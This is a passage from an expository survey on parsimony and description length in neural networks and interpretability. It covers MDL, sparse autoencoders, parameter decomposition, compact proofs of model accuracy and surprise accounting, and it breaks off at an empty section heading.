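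Abudy and colleagues say that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations, but on their task with two kinds of bracket, it replaced the correct network with a smaller, slightly worse one. This saved 252 bits in the network and added about 9 bits to the description of the 500 training strings. At that rate, the correct network would have the shorter total description only after about 14,400 strings. MDL was working as intended, but it can select an approximation when the sample is small.

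They also trained three of the correct networks with gradient descent. They couldn't use MDL here because description length isn't differentiable. The standard penalties again made the networks worse, by up to about four percentage points, while training without a penalty changed the test loss very little. They tried only one strength for each penalty in this experiment, so weaker penalties might have done less damage.

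The MDL networks lost little or no accuracy on these tasks, but finding them took a lot of computation. Each run of the genetic algorithm used 252 processor cores for up to 48 hours, whereas a personal computer finished all the gradient descent experiments in under an hour. The largest perfect network in the study had a description of only 967 bits, and nobody has shown that this kind of search could work for a language model.

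### Compressing the representation

Yi Ma and colleagues apply parsimony to a network's activations instead of its weights. They want similar inputs to have representations that take few bits to record, while different groups of inputs remain easy to tell apart. Their measure of length, the coding rate, is

R(Z) = ½ log₂ det(I + (d / nε²) Z Zᵀ)

where Z contains n vectors of activations, each with d numbers, I is the identity matrix and ε is the permitted error. R estimates how many bits it takes to record each vector to that accuracy. The determinant, written det, gets larger as the vectors spread out in more directions. The formula is smooth, so gradient descent can use it.

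Rate reduction compares the rate for all the vectors with the average rate for the groups:

ΔR = R(Z) − Σ (n_k / n) R(Z_k)

Here Z_k contains the n_k vectors in group k. Suppose the vectors have two dimensions and length 1, and the permitted error is 0.1. Half represent cats and lie along a horizontal line, on both sides of zero, and half represent dogs and lie along a vertical line. Recording a vector takes 6.66 bits if we treat them all as one group and 3.83 bits if we treat each animal separately, so the rate reduction is 2.83 bits. If cats and dogs lie along the same line, both figures are 3.83 bits and the reduction is zero. It is also zero if each animal's vectors spread equally horizontally and vertically.

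Maximising the rate reduction makes each group compact and keeps the groups apart. Compression alone would make every vector zero, which would give the shortest code but a useless representation.

*White-Box Transformers via Sparse Rate Reduction* (2023) designs a transformer called CRATE using a version of this objective that also favours activations that are mostly zero. Each layer performs one optimisation step that compresses the vectors towards a set of lower-dimensional spaces and another that makes them sparser.

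The compression step has nearly the same form as attention. An ordinary attention head uses one matrix to compute each token's query, another to compute the keys that queries are compared with, and a third to compute the values, which carry information between tokens. CRATE uses a single matrix for all three, because its derivation requires only one. The sparsification step replaces the layer of neurons that ordinarily follows attention.

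This network is a white box in the sense that every operation has a known mathematical purpose, but we may still not know what it has learned. A longer version of the paper, subtitled *Compression Is All There Is?* (2023), explains that the network learns the spaces, and the patterns used for sparsification, from data. So we could know that a layer compresses tokens towards 12 spaces and still not know what any of them represents. In the network that adds numbers on a circle, by contrast, Nanda and colleagues could say what the learned frequencies were for.

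The first paper reports strong results on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, and on transferring what the network learned to other tasks. But it aimed to test the simplest version of the design, not to compete with heavily engineered transformers. The results show that a network built around compression can work on real images, but not how much accuracy it loses compared with a transformer that gets the same amount of engineering.

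### A new network for every puzzle

Liao and Gu (2025), in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, applied description length to ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark meant to test how well a system learns from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Their system, CompressARC, trains a 76,000-parameter network from scratch for each puzzle, using only that puzzle.

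The network turns a set of random numbers into all of the puzzle's grids, including the missing answer. Training minimises

L = KL(N(μ, Σ) ‖ N(0, I)) + cross-entropy on the known grids

The first term of the loss is the number of bits needed to describe the network's input, calculated by comparing a narrow bell curve with a broad one, as Hinton and van Camp did for weights. The second term is the number of bits needed to correct the known grids. The missing answer adds nothing to the loss, so the network can fill it in any way. Liao and Gu rely on Occam's razor. A short description of the known grids should capture the rule, which should then produce the right answer.

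Too much compression can remove information that a network needs to get the right answer. In one puzzle, lines divide a grid into boxes, and the colour of each outer box depends on its direction from the centre. After training, only four of the 18 parts of the network's input still contained information. They recorded where the dividing lines were and which colour went with which direction, much as a person might summarise the puzzle. In some other runs, one of these four parts also lost its information, and the network usually got the puzzle wrong.

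CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles, with about 20 minutes of training per puzzle and two guesses at each answer. A standard image network trained only on each puzzle's own examples solved 0.75% of the evaluation set.

That comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from description length, because the architectures were also very different. Liao and Gu designed CompressARC's network to treat all colours alike and to work equally well when a grid is rotated or flipped. They included operations such as moving a pattern by one pixel, and used the training puzzles to guide the design. This supports Brooks's point that human knowledge can move from the data into the architecture.

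CompressARC's loss also leaves out the bits for the weights. At 16 bits each, 76,000 weights take 1.2 million bits, while a 10-by-10 grid in ten colours takes only 332 bits uncompressed. Counting the weights would make the whole program much longer than the puzzle it describes. The design reduces this problem because the network treats all colours alike and all directions alike, so information about a particular colour or direction has to enter through the input, where the loss counts it. But CompressARC still minimises only part of a description length, and much of the simplicity is built in by hand.

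Large models score far higher than CompressARC. OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% in 2024, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5%. The scores can't be compared exactly, because CompressARC was tested on public puzzles and o3 on a semi-private set, which the foundation also normally uses to verify newer models. But this difference is very unlikely to explain a gap of more than 60 points.

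The large models had also learned from an enormous amount of other data, so their scores don't show that a 76,000-parameter network learned poorly from its one puzzle. CompressARC solves some of these puzzles without pretraining, but too few to show that pretraining is unnecessary for the rest.

### When simplicity costs almost nothing

Rudin, Lesia Semenova and their colleagues have developed an argument for why simple models often match complex ones on noisy tabular data, such as medical or lending records. It starts from Breiman's observation that many models can fit the same data almost equally well, which he called the Rashomon effect. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) uses "Rashomon set" for all the models in a class that do nearly as well as the best one, and argues that a large set is likely to contain some simple models.

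The argument assumes that for every complex model there is a simple one whose predictions differ from it by at most a small amount, δ. If the Rashomon set contains a complex model and everything within δ of it, then it also contains that simple model. If the set contains several such regions that don't overlap, each has a different simple model. We can therefore know that a good simple model exists before we find it, although finding it may still take a long search.

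*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) reports that on tabular data, a single decision tree about five questions deep can often match boosted trees, which combine the predictions of many trees.

Noise helps because it narrows the measured differences in accuracy between models. Suppose a complex model has learned the true rule exactly, and a simple model gets 5% of cases wrong. If noise then flips 30% of the labels at random, the complex model disagrees with 30% of them and the simple model with 32%, so the gap falls from five points to two. With only 1,000 test cases, we might not be able to tell which model is better.

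*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) shows that noisier data lead to larger Rashomon ratios, meaning that a larger share of the models in a class do nearly as well as the best. This is partly because complex models tend to overfit noisy data, so an analyst who checks them on held-out cases will often choose a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models are good.

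The argument stops applying when there is little noise or when no simple model is close to the complex one. Rudin attributes the success of complex networks on images to the lack of noise. For language, the lack of a close simple model seems a better explanation, because predicting text well requires many facts. A decision tree that asks at most five yes-or-no questions before answering can give at most 32 different answers, so it couldn't store the birthdays of 33 people born on different days.

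## How is the length of an explanation measured?

Most large networks are trained with no direct limit on their complexity, so anyone who wants to understand one has to explain it as it is. We can try to measure the explanation's length in bits, as MDL does for models. The count still depends on a code, but for an explanation it also depends on what a person can read.

### Rewriting activations as a list of features

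Suppose a layer of a language model produces 4,096 activations for each token. Single activations often have no clear meaning, because superposition spreads each feature over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_D d_D

Here x is the list of activations, each d is a direction in the same space, and each f is the strength of that direction for the current token. Training minimises the sum's squared error plus a penalty proportional to the total strength, and this penalty pushes most strengths to zero.

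Elhage and colleagues, for example, describe a network that stored five features in two activations, with the feature directions arranged as a pentagon. If feature 1 points along the first axis, an SAE with five entries could rewrite the activations (0.25, 0.76) as "feature 2, at strength 0.8". In a language model, researchers label an entry by looking at the text that activates it.

Researchers usually prefer an SAE with fewer active entries, as long as its error is low. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) object that this favours enormous dictionaries. In the extreme, every activation pattern in the data has its own entry, and only one entry is active at a time. They propose choosing the SAE with the shortest description instead. In their version of the two-part code, Alice sends Bob the dictionary once, then the active entries and their strengths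 for each token.

Suppose the dictionary has 16,384 entries, of which 32 are active. Naming one entry takes log₂ 16,384 = 14 bits, so naming 32 in order takes 448. But the order doesn't matter, and 32 names can come in about 2.6 × 10^35 orders, which saves 118 bits. Writing C(16,384, 32) for the number of ways to choose the entries, we get

log₂ C(16,384, 32) ≈ 330 bits

Recording each strength at 8-bit precision adds 256 bits, for a total of 586. The original 4,096 activations take 32,768 bits at the same precision, about 56 times as many.

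Ayonrinde and colleagues use a simpler upper limit that counts the bits for each name in full, which would give 704 bits here. For an SAE with 25,000 entries on a layer of GPT-2, with 65 active and 7 bits per strength, the limit is 1,405 bits per token. The layer's 768 activations would take 5,376 bits. They also consider a dictionary with an entry for every possible sequence of 128 tokens, and report 13,993 bits per token for it. They seem to have multiplied the 1,999 bits for naming an entry by the 7 bits for its strength, whereas their formula adds them, giving 2,006. With that correction, the SAE still has the shortest code of the three, but by a much smaller margin.

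### The dictionary and the error

Ayonrinde and colleagues include the dictionary in their definition but leave it out of all these totals, because Alice sends it only once while the lists grow with the number of tokens. This is reasonable if the dictionary has a fixed size. In the first example, the dictionary takes 16,384 × 4,096 × 8 bits, or about 537 million. The saving is 32,182 bits per token, so it takes about 17,000 tokens to offset the dictionary.

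If the dictionary can grow with the data, leaving it out of the description length favours memorisation. Suppose we have a billion tokens and give each token's activations their own dictionary entry. Naming one entry in a billion takes 30 bits, almost 20 times fewer than the SAE's 586. But the dictionary itself takes 33 trillion bits, as many as sending all the activations without an SAE.

We also have to count the reconstruction error. The GPT-2 SAE accounts for 93% of the variance in the activations. If the SAE in our example did equally well, its typical error on each activation would be about 26% of the activation's typical size. Correcting an error of that size takes about 1.9 fewer bits than sending the activation, so the corrections would take 6.1 bits each, or about 24,900 bits per token. The total would be about 25,500 bits, only 22% shorter than the original.

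Requiring the error to be corrected exactly may be too strict, since some of it may not affect what the network does. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore set a tolerance and compare only SAEs that meet it. The tolerance can apply to the error in the activations or to the rise in the model's loss when the SAE's output replaces them. Either is fair, but we can learn little from an explanation's length unless we also know its tolerance.

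### Feature splitting

A larger dictionary often replaces one entry with several narrower ones, a pattern researchers call feature splitting. Some splits capture a real distinction, but others add little, such as a split into dozens of entries for the letter P in different contexts.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a small model to show when a split shortens the description. Two features, A and B, are each on or off. An SAE can have one entry for each feature and turn on both entries when both features are present, or it can have three entries, for A alone, B alone and both together. The table applies their formulas to features that are each on for 10% of tokens. The bit counts cover sending each entry's on-off state separately and exclude the dictionary.

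| | Average active entries | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| A and B unrelated, two entries | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| A and B unrelated, three entries | 0.19 | 0.95 |
| Both on for 8% of tokens, two entries | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Both on for 8% of tokens, three entries | 0.12 | 0.69 |

Splitting always reduces the number of active entries, so an SAE trained only for sparsity will split even unrelated features. The description gets shorter only if A and B occur together often enough. Even then, a third entry adds 32,768 bits to the dictionary in our example, and it takes about 130,000 tokens to save that many bits.

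A more elaborate code could exploit the relation between A and B without a third entry. Ayonrinde and colleagues rule out most such codes because they want a reader to be able to understand each feature separately. A dictionary with 16,384 entries has 134 million pairs, and nobody could keep track of how all of them interact. They allow hierarchies, in which "bird" can be active only when "animal" is. This always takes fewer bits than separate entries for birds and other animals, although it makes more entries active at once. Their measure is therefore the length of the shortest description that a person can read one feature at a time, which may be much longer than the shortest possible description.

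The researchers tested the approach on MNIST by training SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error. The sparsest SAE had dictionary entries that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while the least sparse had small fragments and dots. The SAE with the shortest description fell between them, and its entries looked like pen strokes that several digits could share. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one simple dataset, and they judged the entries by eye.

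The bit count also excludes the entries' labels. Bob can rebuild the activations from the index numbers of the active entries, but a person needs to know what entry 9,041 means. At ten words per label, 16,384 labels would take about 164,000 words, the length of a long novel. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that turning the entries into ordinary language is a further step.

### A curve instead of a list

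A list of features can also hide a simpler pattern. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives only tokens, so it has to count the characters in the current line, compare that count with the width of earlier lines and check whether the next word fits. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters wide and the last one has 42 so far. The next word is "aluminum", which takes ten characters with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line.

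They first looked for features with a relative of the SAE with a dictionary of 10 million features. Ten of these features tracked the number of characters in the line. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, so usually two were active at once. Dictionaries of other sizes had the same family of features, though some of the features split by line width.

The overlap suggested that the features marked points along a curve. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activations at each character count from 1 to 150 and found that six dimensions captured 95% of the variation between the averages. In those dimensions, the averages form a twisting curve, and position along the curve gives the count. When they moved the activations from the point for 42 characters to the point for another count, the model changed its prediction about whether to break the line.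 Removing the six dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise.

The curve uses fewer dimensions than a separate perpendicular direction for each count, which would take 150. A single straight line would require either very large activations or neighbouring counts so close together that noise would blur them. The curve also makes it easy to compare the current count with the line width. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the count so that it lines up with a similar curve for the width, offset by a few characters. A head then responds strongly when the line is nearly full, whatever its width. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

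We can compare the lengths of the two descriptions in bits. Stating a count from 1 to 150 takes 7.2 bits. Describing it with the ten features takes 21.5 bits, with 5.5 to identify the two active features and 8 for the strength of each. The difference is larger when the count is compared with the line width. If ten features for the count interact with ten for the width, a list of the interactions may have to cover 100 pairs, whereas one rotation describes the whole operation.

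Gurnee and colleagues call this extra length a "complexity tax" on explanations made of features. They still used the features to find the curve. They had first tried without them and made little progress, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The geometric description also takes researchers a lot of time, and it is straightforward only when they know which quantity the curve represents. Nobody has a comparable description of most of what a language model represents, so for now the longer list of features is often the only one available.

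### Taking the weights apart

An SAE describes the activations at some point in the network but not how the weights produced them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) instead splits each weight matrix into a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. For example, a piece might read (1, −1) and write (2, 0, 1). If the input is (5, 3), the reading is 5 − 3 = 2 and the output is (4, 0, 2). If the input is (4, 4), the reading and the output are both zero. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

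The pieces, plus a small remainder, must add up to the original weights. A second network estimates how important each piece is for each token, and training pushes most of these estimates to zero. The model should then give nearly the same output when any combination of the unimportant pieces is switched off, fully or partly. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and also searches for those that disrupt the output most, which is the adversarial ablation.

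Testing all the combinations of unimportant pieces switched on and off guards against an extreme form of feature splitting. Suppose someone invents a separate piece for each training example, designed to give the right output on that example, and marks all the other pieces as unimportant there. With the others all switched off, the output is correct, even though the pieces have nothing to do with how the network works. But if some of the others stay on, they interfere and the output is wrong. An ordinary SAE doesn't have to pass this test.

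Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them in the matrices they split. They allowed up to 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 remained in use. On average, 205 of these were important for each token.

The pieces do not reproduce the model perfectly. The original model's loss was 2.71, and using all the pieces without the remainder raised it to 2.72. Using only the important ones raised it to between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached that level after 8% to 12% of its training computation. For comparison, Bushnaq and colleagues cite an earlier test in which an SAE with 16 million entries replaced a single layer of GPT-4, and the result was equivalent to 10% of the training computation. They caution that such percentages may not be comparable between models.

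The method makes the explanation of each token much shorter, but it may not shorten the explanation of the whole network. Each piece has between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on its matrix, so 10,000 pieces have between 15 and 38 million, compared with 28 million in the matrices they describe. The 205 pieces for one token have fewer than 800,000 numbers, and a reader who has studied a piece can use it again to explain other tokens.

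Bushnaq and colleagues also compared their pieces with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. With each method's standard training, the pieces gave a lower loss for the same number of active parts, under three ways of counting them. But the pieces were trained to preserve the model's final output, while the transcoders were trained to match individual layers. When the training objectives matched, the pieces no longer had a clear advantage, though they performed better than the transcoders on objectives they hadn't been trained on.

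The parts were about as easy to interpret as standard transcoders, excluding cases in which a part had very low importance. In the test, a language model was given several passages that activated a part and one that didn't, and had to pick the odd one out.

The evidence on feature splitting is better. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many pieces available, the number in use (by a slightly different definition of use) stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size.

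The adversarial test gave a worse result. In this test, a search chose which supposedly unimportant pieces to switch off, and the researchers measured how far the model's predictions moved, using a divergence that is zero for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 25 after 160 and 40 after 320, so switching off a harmful enough combination of these pieces can drastically change the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, because a search can add up tiny effects from many pieces that hardly matter in practice. They don't know how much robustness is enough, so it is unclear whether explanations of single tokens will combine into an explanation of the whole model.

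They also acknowledge that a short description of the weights in use is only a proxy for a short description of the computation. In the hand-built parity network, for example, the hidden neurons all add up the same ten bits, so the weights into them form a single rank-one piece, and the weights into the output neuron form another. These two pieces describe every connection, but with the same weights the network would compute a different function if its hidden neurons switched on at other totals. Bushnaq and colleagues found a related problem in their model, where some pieces seemed to do two unrelated jobs, depending on whether the reading was positive or negative. They say that finding a general measure of how simple a piece's computation is remains an open problem.

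### Short for the model and short for people

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, separate the part of an explanation's length that depends on the model from the part that depends on the reader. Their framework uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together, but the total is a simple sum:

explanation length = wiring + parts + interpretation

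The representation cost is the sum of two terms. The wiring term is the number of bits needed to say how the parts connect, and the parts term is the number needed to say what each part computes. The interpretation cost is the number of bits needed to relate what the parts compute to ideas that people already have. Gauderis and colleagues prove that the sum of these two costs is an upper limit on the length of the shortest version of the explanation. They also require faithfulness part by part, which means a reader must be able to reconstruct what each part computes from its explanation, within a set tolerance. Matching the model's final output is not enough.

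Breaking a model into smaller parts makes each part simpler but adds wiring between them. Suppose a layer takes 50,000 bits to describe as a single part. Dividing it into 20 parts of 1,000 bits each, with 5,000 bits of wiring, lowers the representation cost to 25,000 bits. Under the parsimony criterion, this improves the explanation only if the interpretation cost rises by no more than the 25,000 bits saved.

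Computers can measure and reduce the representation cost, but nobody has a good way to measure the interpretation cost. Gauderis and colleagues therefore choose a code that gives short descriptions to the kinds of structure they expect people to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. If models with shorter descriptions in this code also have lower interpretation costs, any change that shortens the representation will improve the explanation. They base the choice on a conjecture called explanatory optimism, that people can understand most of the important behaviour of an intelligent system. They reason that a model that does a task well will use regularities that people also use.

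The guarantee therefore depends on the conjecture that what is short for the model is also short for people. Gauderis and colleagues correctly say that their formal results don't require this conjecture to be true, because the results only show what follows if code length matches how hard something is for people to understand. But without evidence of that match, compressing the model might not make it easier to understand.

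The circular method for addition shows how an explanation's length could differ from the effort needed to interpret it. The method is much more compact than a table of 12,769 sums, but someone who has never learned trigonometry can use the table immediately and would need several lessons to follow the method. An engineer who knows the trigonometric identities needs only a few lines, just as a reader who owns Hamlet needs only the words "Text of Hamlet". Gauderis and colleagues also note that standard description length assumes a reader with unlimited ability to compute, which is a poor model of a person.

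### When several explanations fit

Even with an agreed code, the evidence might fit more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with networks small enough for an exhaustive search. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR (two-bit parity).

They first looked for circuits by deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections, and found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. They then tried to label each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with its activations. Each circuit had about 536 such labellings on average, giving more than 45,000 explanations of one tiny network.

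They also worked in the other direction, starting with two possible algorithms and looking for neurons that might carry out their steps. To test a match, they changed the neurons' values and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms passed perfectly, with 159 different placements between them.

Simplicity can fail to decide between two explanations. We can write XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". If "but not" and "without" each count as one gate, both versions use three gates. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity couldn't single out one explanation in their experiments. They also ask whether one extra node justifies rejecting a completely different explanation. A node might take only a few bits to describe, and a different code could reverse a difference that small.

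XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, which leaves many ways to label a neuron. But larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, and Méloux and colleagues suggest that this training makes a network use its neurons more efficiently. They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that language models may be different, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

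Some of this ambiguity comes from weak tests. A circuit passed if it gave the right outputs with everything else removed. Bushnaq and colleagues require that unimportant parts can be removed in any combination, which is much harder to satisfy. Stricter tests would probably reject many of the 85 circuits. Some pairs of explanations are also compatible. The ten counting features and the curve in Claude describe the same thing, whereas two algorithms with different intermediate steps can't both be what the network does.

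### The cost of finding the shortest explanation

Checking every possible circuit is feasible only for tiny networks. Nanda's addition network has 512 neurons, which form 2^512, or about 10^154, subsets. In *Complexity-Theoretic Limits on the Promises of Artificial Neural Network Reverse-Engineering*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024) report a proof that basic questions about finding circuits are infeasible to answer, even approximately.

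The problem also affects models that people consider transparent. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) considers explaining a single prediction by finding the smallest set of inputs whose values guarantee it, whatever the values of the other inputs. If a decision tree rejects a loan after five questions, the answers to two of them might have been enough. Following the tree's path is easy, but finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete, meaning that no known method can do it in a reasonable time for every large tree.

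The same task is easy for a single linear model, because we can rank the inputs by how much they influence the result and take the most influential first. The task becomes intractable when just two linear models vote on the answer. Bassan and colleagues also show that making the individual models in a large ensemble smaller doesn't remove the difficulty, though for several other kinds of explanation, limiting the ensemble to a few decision trees does remove it.

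These results are about the worst case, so finding a short explanation may be much easier for a particular trained network. Researchers can also still check an explanation that is good but not the shortest. In practice, they use approximate searches, so the length of the explanation they find is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. This makes comparisons between models harder to interpret. When Gao and colleagues found circuits 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one, they used the same search on both. If that search works less well on dense models, some of the difference comes from the search rather than the models.

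## When does an explanation account for a model's performance?

Explanations of the same length can account for different amounts of a network's behaviour. Researchers usually check how much an explanation accounts for by ablation, which means removing the parts of the network it leaves out and seeing whether the network still works. A more demanding test is whether we can use the explanation to calculate how often the network gets the right answer, without relying on a sample of test cases. We should be able to do this if we know why the network gets the right answer.

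### Turning an explanation into a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied this test to 151 small transformers that have to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 weights. On average, they get 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible sequences right.

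The models all work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so if a sequence contains 50 and 48, the 50 gets about 12 times as much as the 48. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. It copies numbers below about 7 badly, but this matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of sequences.

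Gross and colleagues used this account to prove lower bounds on a network's accuracy. Each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a particular calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy of any network with this design. The second is the calculation for one network. The calculation is much longer than the argument, so they measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

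The longest proof uses no explanation. It runs the network on every sequence and counts the right answers, which takes about 2^47 (140 trillion) operations. A shorter proof uses the fact that an attention head outputs a weighted average. Suppose the sequence is 12, 25, 40, 30. The largest number is 40, and the network gives its answer at the last number, 30. If the network is right on every sequence that ends in 30 and combines 40 with 12, and on every one that ends in 30 and combines 40 with 25, it must also be right on the original. So the proof only has to check combinations of three numbers.

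Even shorter proofs use the finding that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size. They work with pairs of numbers and assume the worst case for everything else.

| What the proof checks | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Pairs of numbers | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
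| Pairs, with attention reduced to its main pattern | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| The same, with a cheaper limit on the error | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

(The guarantees are averages over the 151 networks. Gross and colleagues rounded the other columns to the nearest power of two.)

The second proof takes about four million times fewer operations than the first and lowers the guarantee by less than five points. The saving is larger for longer lists. With 20 numbers, checking every sequence would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times as many as training GPT-3 took. On this task, at least, knowing how a network works can replace such infeasible testing, since their proof based on three numbers guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes.

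The last column of the table counts a proof's unexplained dimensions, which are the numbers it takes from the network without explaining their values. Checking every sequence treats the network as a table with 64 scores for each of 64^4 sequences, or 2^30 numbers. The second proof replaces this with five small tables with 12,800 entries in total. Proofs that used more of the explanation generally had fewer unexplained dimensions and took fewer operations. But the network has only about 8,300 weights, so most of the 2^30 numbers can't vary independently. The measure depends on how a proof divides up the network, and it can be far larger than the amount of information the network contains.

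### Why the short proofs guarantee so little

A proof has to allow for the worst effect the unexplained parts could have. Suppose an explanation leaves out 100 small effects, each of which adds or subtracts 0.01. If their signs are unrelated, they typically add up to about 0.1. A proof can't assume this, so unless the sum is actually calculated, it has to allow for a total of 1.

Gross and colleagues found that one pattern in a model's attention calculation is about 600 times as strong as the next, so an approximation that keeps only that pattern is very accurate. But the pattern comes from the product of several weight matrices, which takes time to compute. When they approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, their limit on the total error was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the guarantee useless. They suspect that in many cases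 there is no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up.

A low guarantee is therefore hard to interpret. The explanation might be wrong, or it might be right about everything important but leave small errors that nobody can bound without a lot of computation. Comparing networks helps somewhat, because within one type of proof, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, with an R² of 0.41 in the clearest case. Across types, proofs that used more of the explanation gave lower guarantees because they also discarded more detail.

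The proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights about these networks. The networks are also unusually simple, with attention but no layers of neurons. Gross and colleagues planned to try modular addition next, in a transformer that has both.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded this work, thinks that proofs are unworkable for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) compares the difficulty to proving that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros. Nobody has proved this, but a tenth is the natural estimate because nobody knows of any relevant pattern. ARC wants to reason about networks in the same way, using "heuristic explanations" that give a best estimate by treating the parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a relation. Anyone can revise the estimate by pointing out more structure.

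ARC tried this on the transformers that find the largest number, and its estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. But a heuristic explanation doesn't guarantee anything, and its estimate can be badly wrong if the explanation leaves out an important relation.

### Counting surprise

Without proofs, ARC needs another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Its method, surprise accounting, adds two quantities, both in bits:

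total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the facts about the network that the explanation relies on and that could have been different. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems once we know those facts. The terms play the same roles as a proof's length and the looseness of its guarantee, but unlike those two quantities, they share a unit, so we can add them.

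ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. The inputs go into two halves, each with seven AND or OR gates in a tree, and a final gate combines the results. The gates look random, yet the circuit outputs TRUE for all 256 possible input combinations.

Without an explanation, each output could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. We first specify that the final gate is an OR, which takes one bit because it could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs, so each TRUE now carries log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits of surprise, and the total, including the bit for the gate, falls to 107.25 bits.

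The two halves have the same shape, so each connection in one has a partner in the other, which makes 15 pairs including the two connections into the final gate. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. Specifying this pattern takes 15 bits. It makes the two halves disagree slightly more often than chance, which raises the probability of a final TRUE from 75% to 78.125%.

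Finally, wherever one half has an AND gate, the other has an OR. Stating this takes seven more bits and completes the explanation. By De Morgan's laws, "not (A and B)" equals "(not A) or (not B)", so if we negate all the inputs to a circuit and swap its ANDs and ORs, it always gives the opposite answer. The two halves of ARC's circuit therefore always give opposite answers, and the final OR gate always outputs TRUE.

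| Facts in the explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| Final OR gate | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Final OR gate and pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| All of these and the pattern of ANDs and ORs | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 bits to describe and by itself saves barely more than that. Someone who kept only the facts that helped immediately might discard it and never reach the 23-bit explanation.

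To judge whether 23 bits is the best possible total, ARC compares it with the amount of selection that went into producing the behaviour. The circuit's designer filled in one half at random, copied it in reversed form and joined the two with an OR gate. For a circuit with random gates to have this structure, 23 yes-or-no choices would have had to come out right. The explanation also uses 23 bits, so there is no reason to expect a better one. By the same reasoning, a lookup table can be a good explanation of a network that has memorised unrelated facts, as long as no other explanation has a lower total.

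The sum resembles MDL's two-part code, but surprise accounting scores explanations of a given model, while MDL selects a model to describe data. Applied to the 256 inputs and their outputs, MDL would select a much simpler circuit that ignores its inputs and always outputs TRUE. That circuit describes the data well, but it doesn't explain why the original circuit, with all its gates, behaves the same way.

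The 23 bits depend on a reference class, the population of circuits with which we compare this one, much as a description length in MDL depends on the choice of language. ARC's calculation assumes that each gate is equally likely to be AND or OR, and that each connection is equally likely to have a NOT gate or not. If nine circuits out of ten ended in an OR gate, noticing the OR would add only 0.15 bits. If we compared the circuit only with others made by copying and reversing one half, its constant output wouldn't be surprising at all. Nobody has settled which class is right for a trained network, so different people could reach different totals for the same explanation.

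### Competing with random tests

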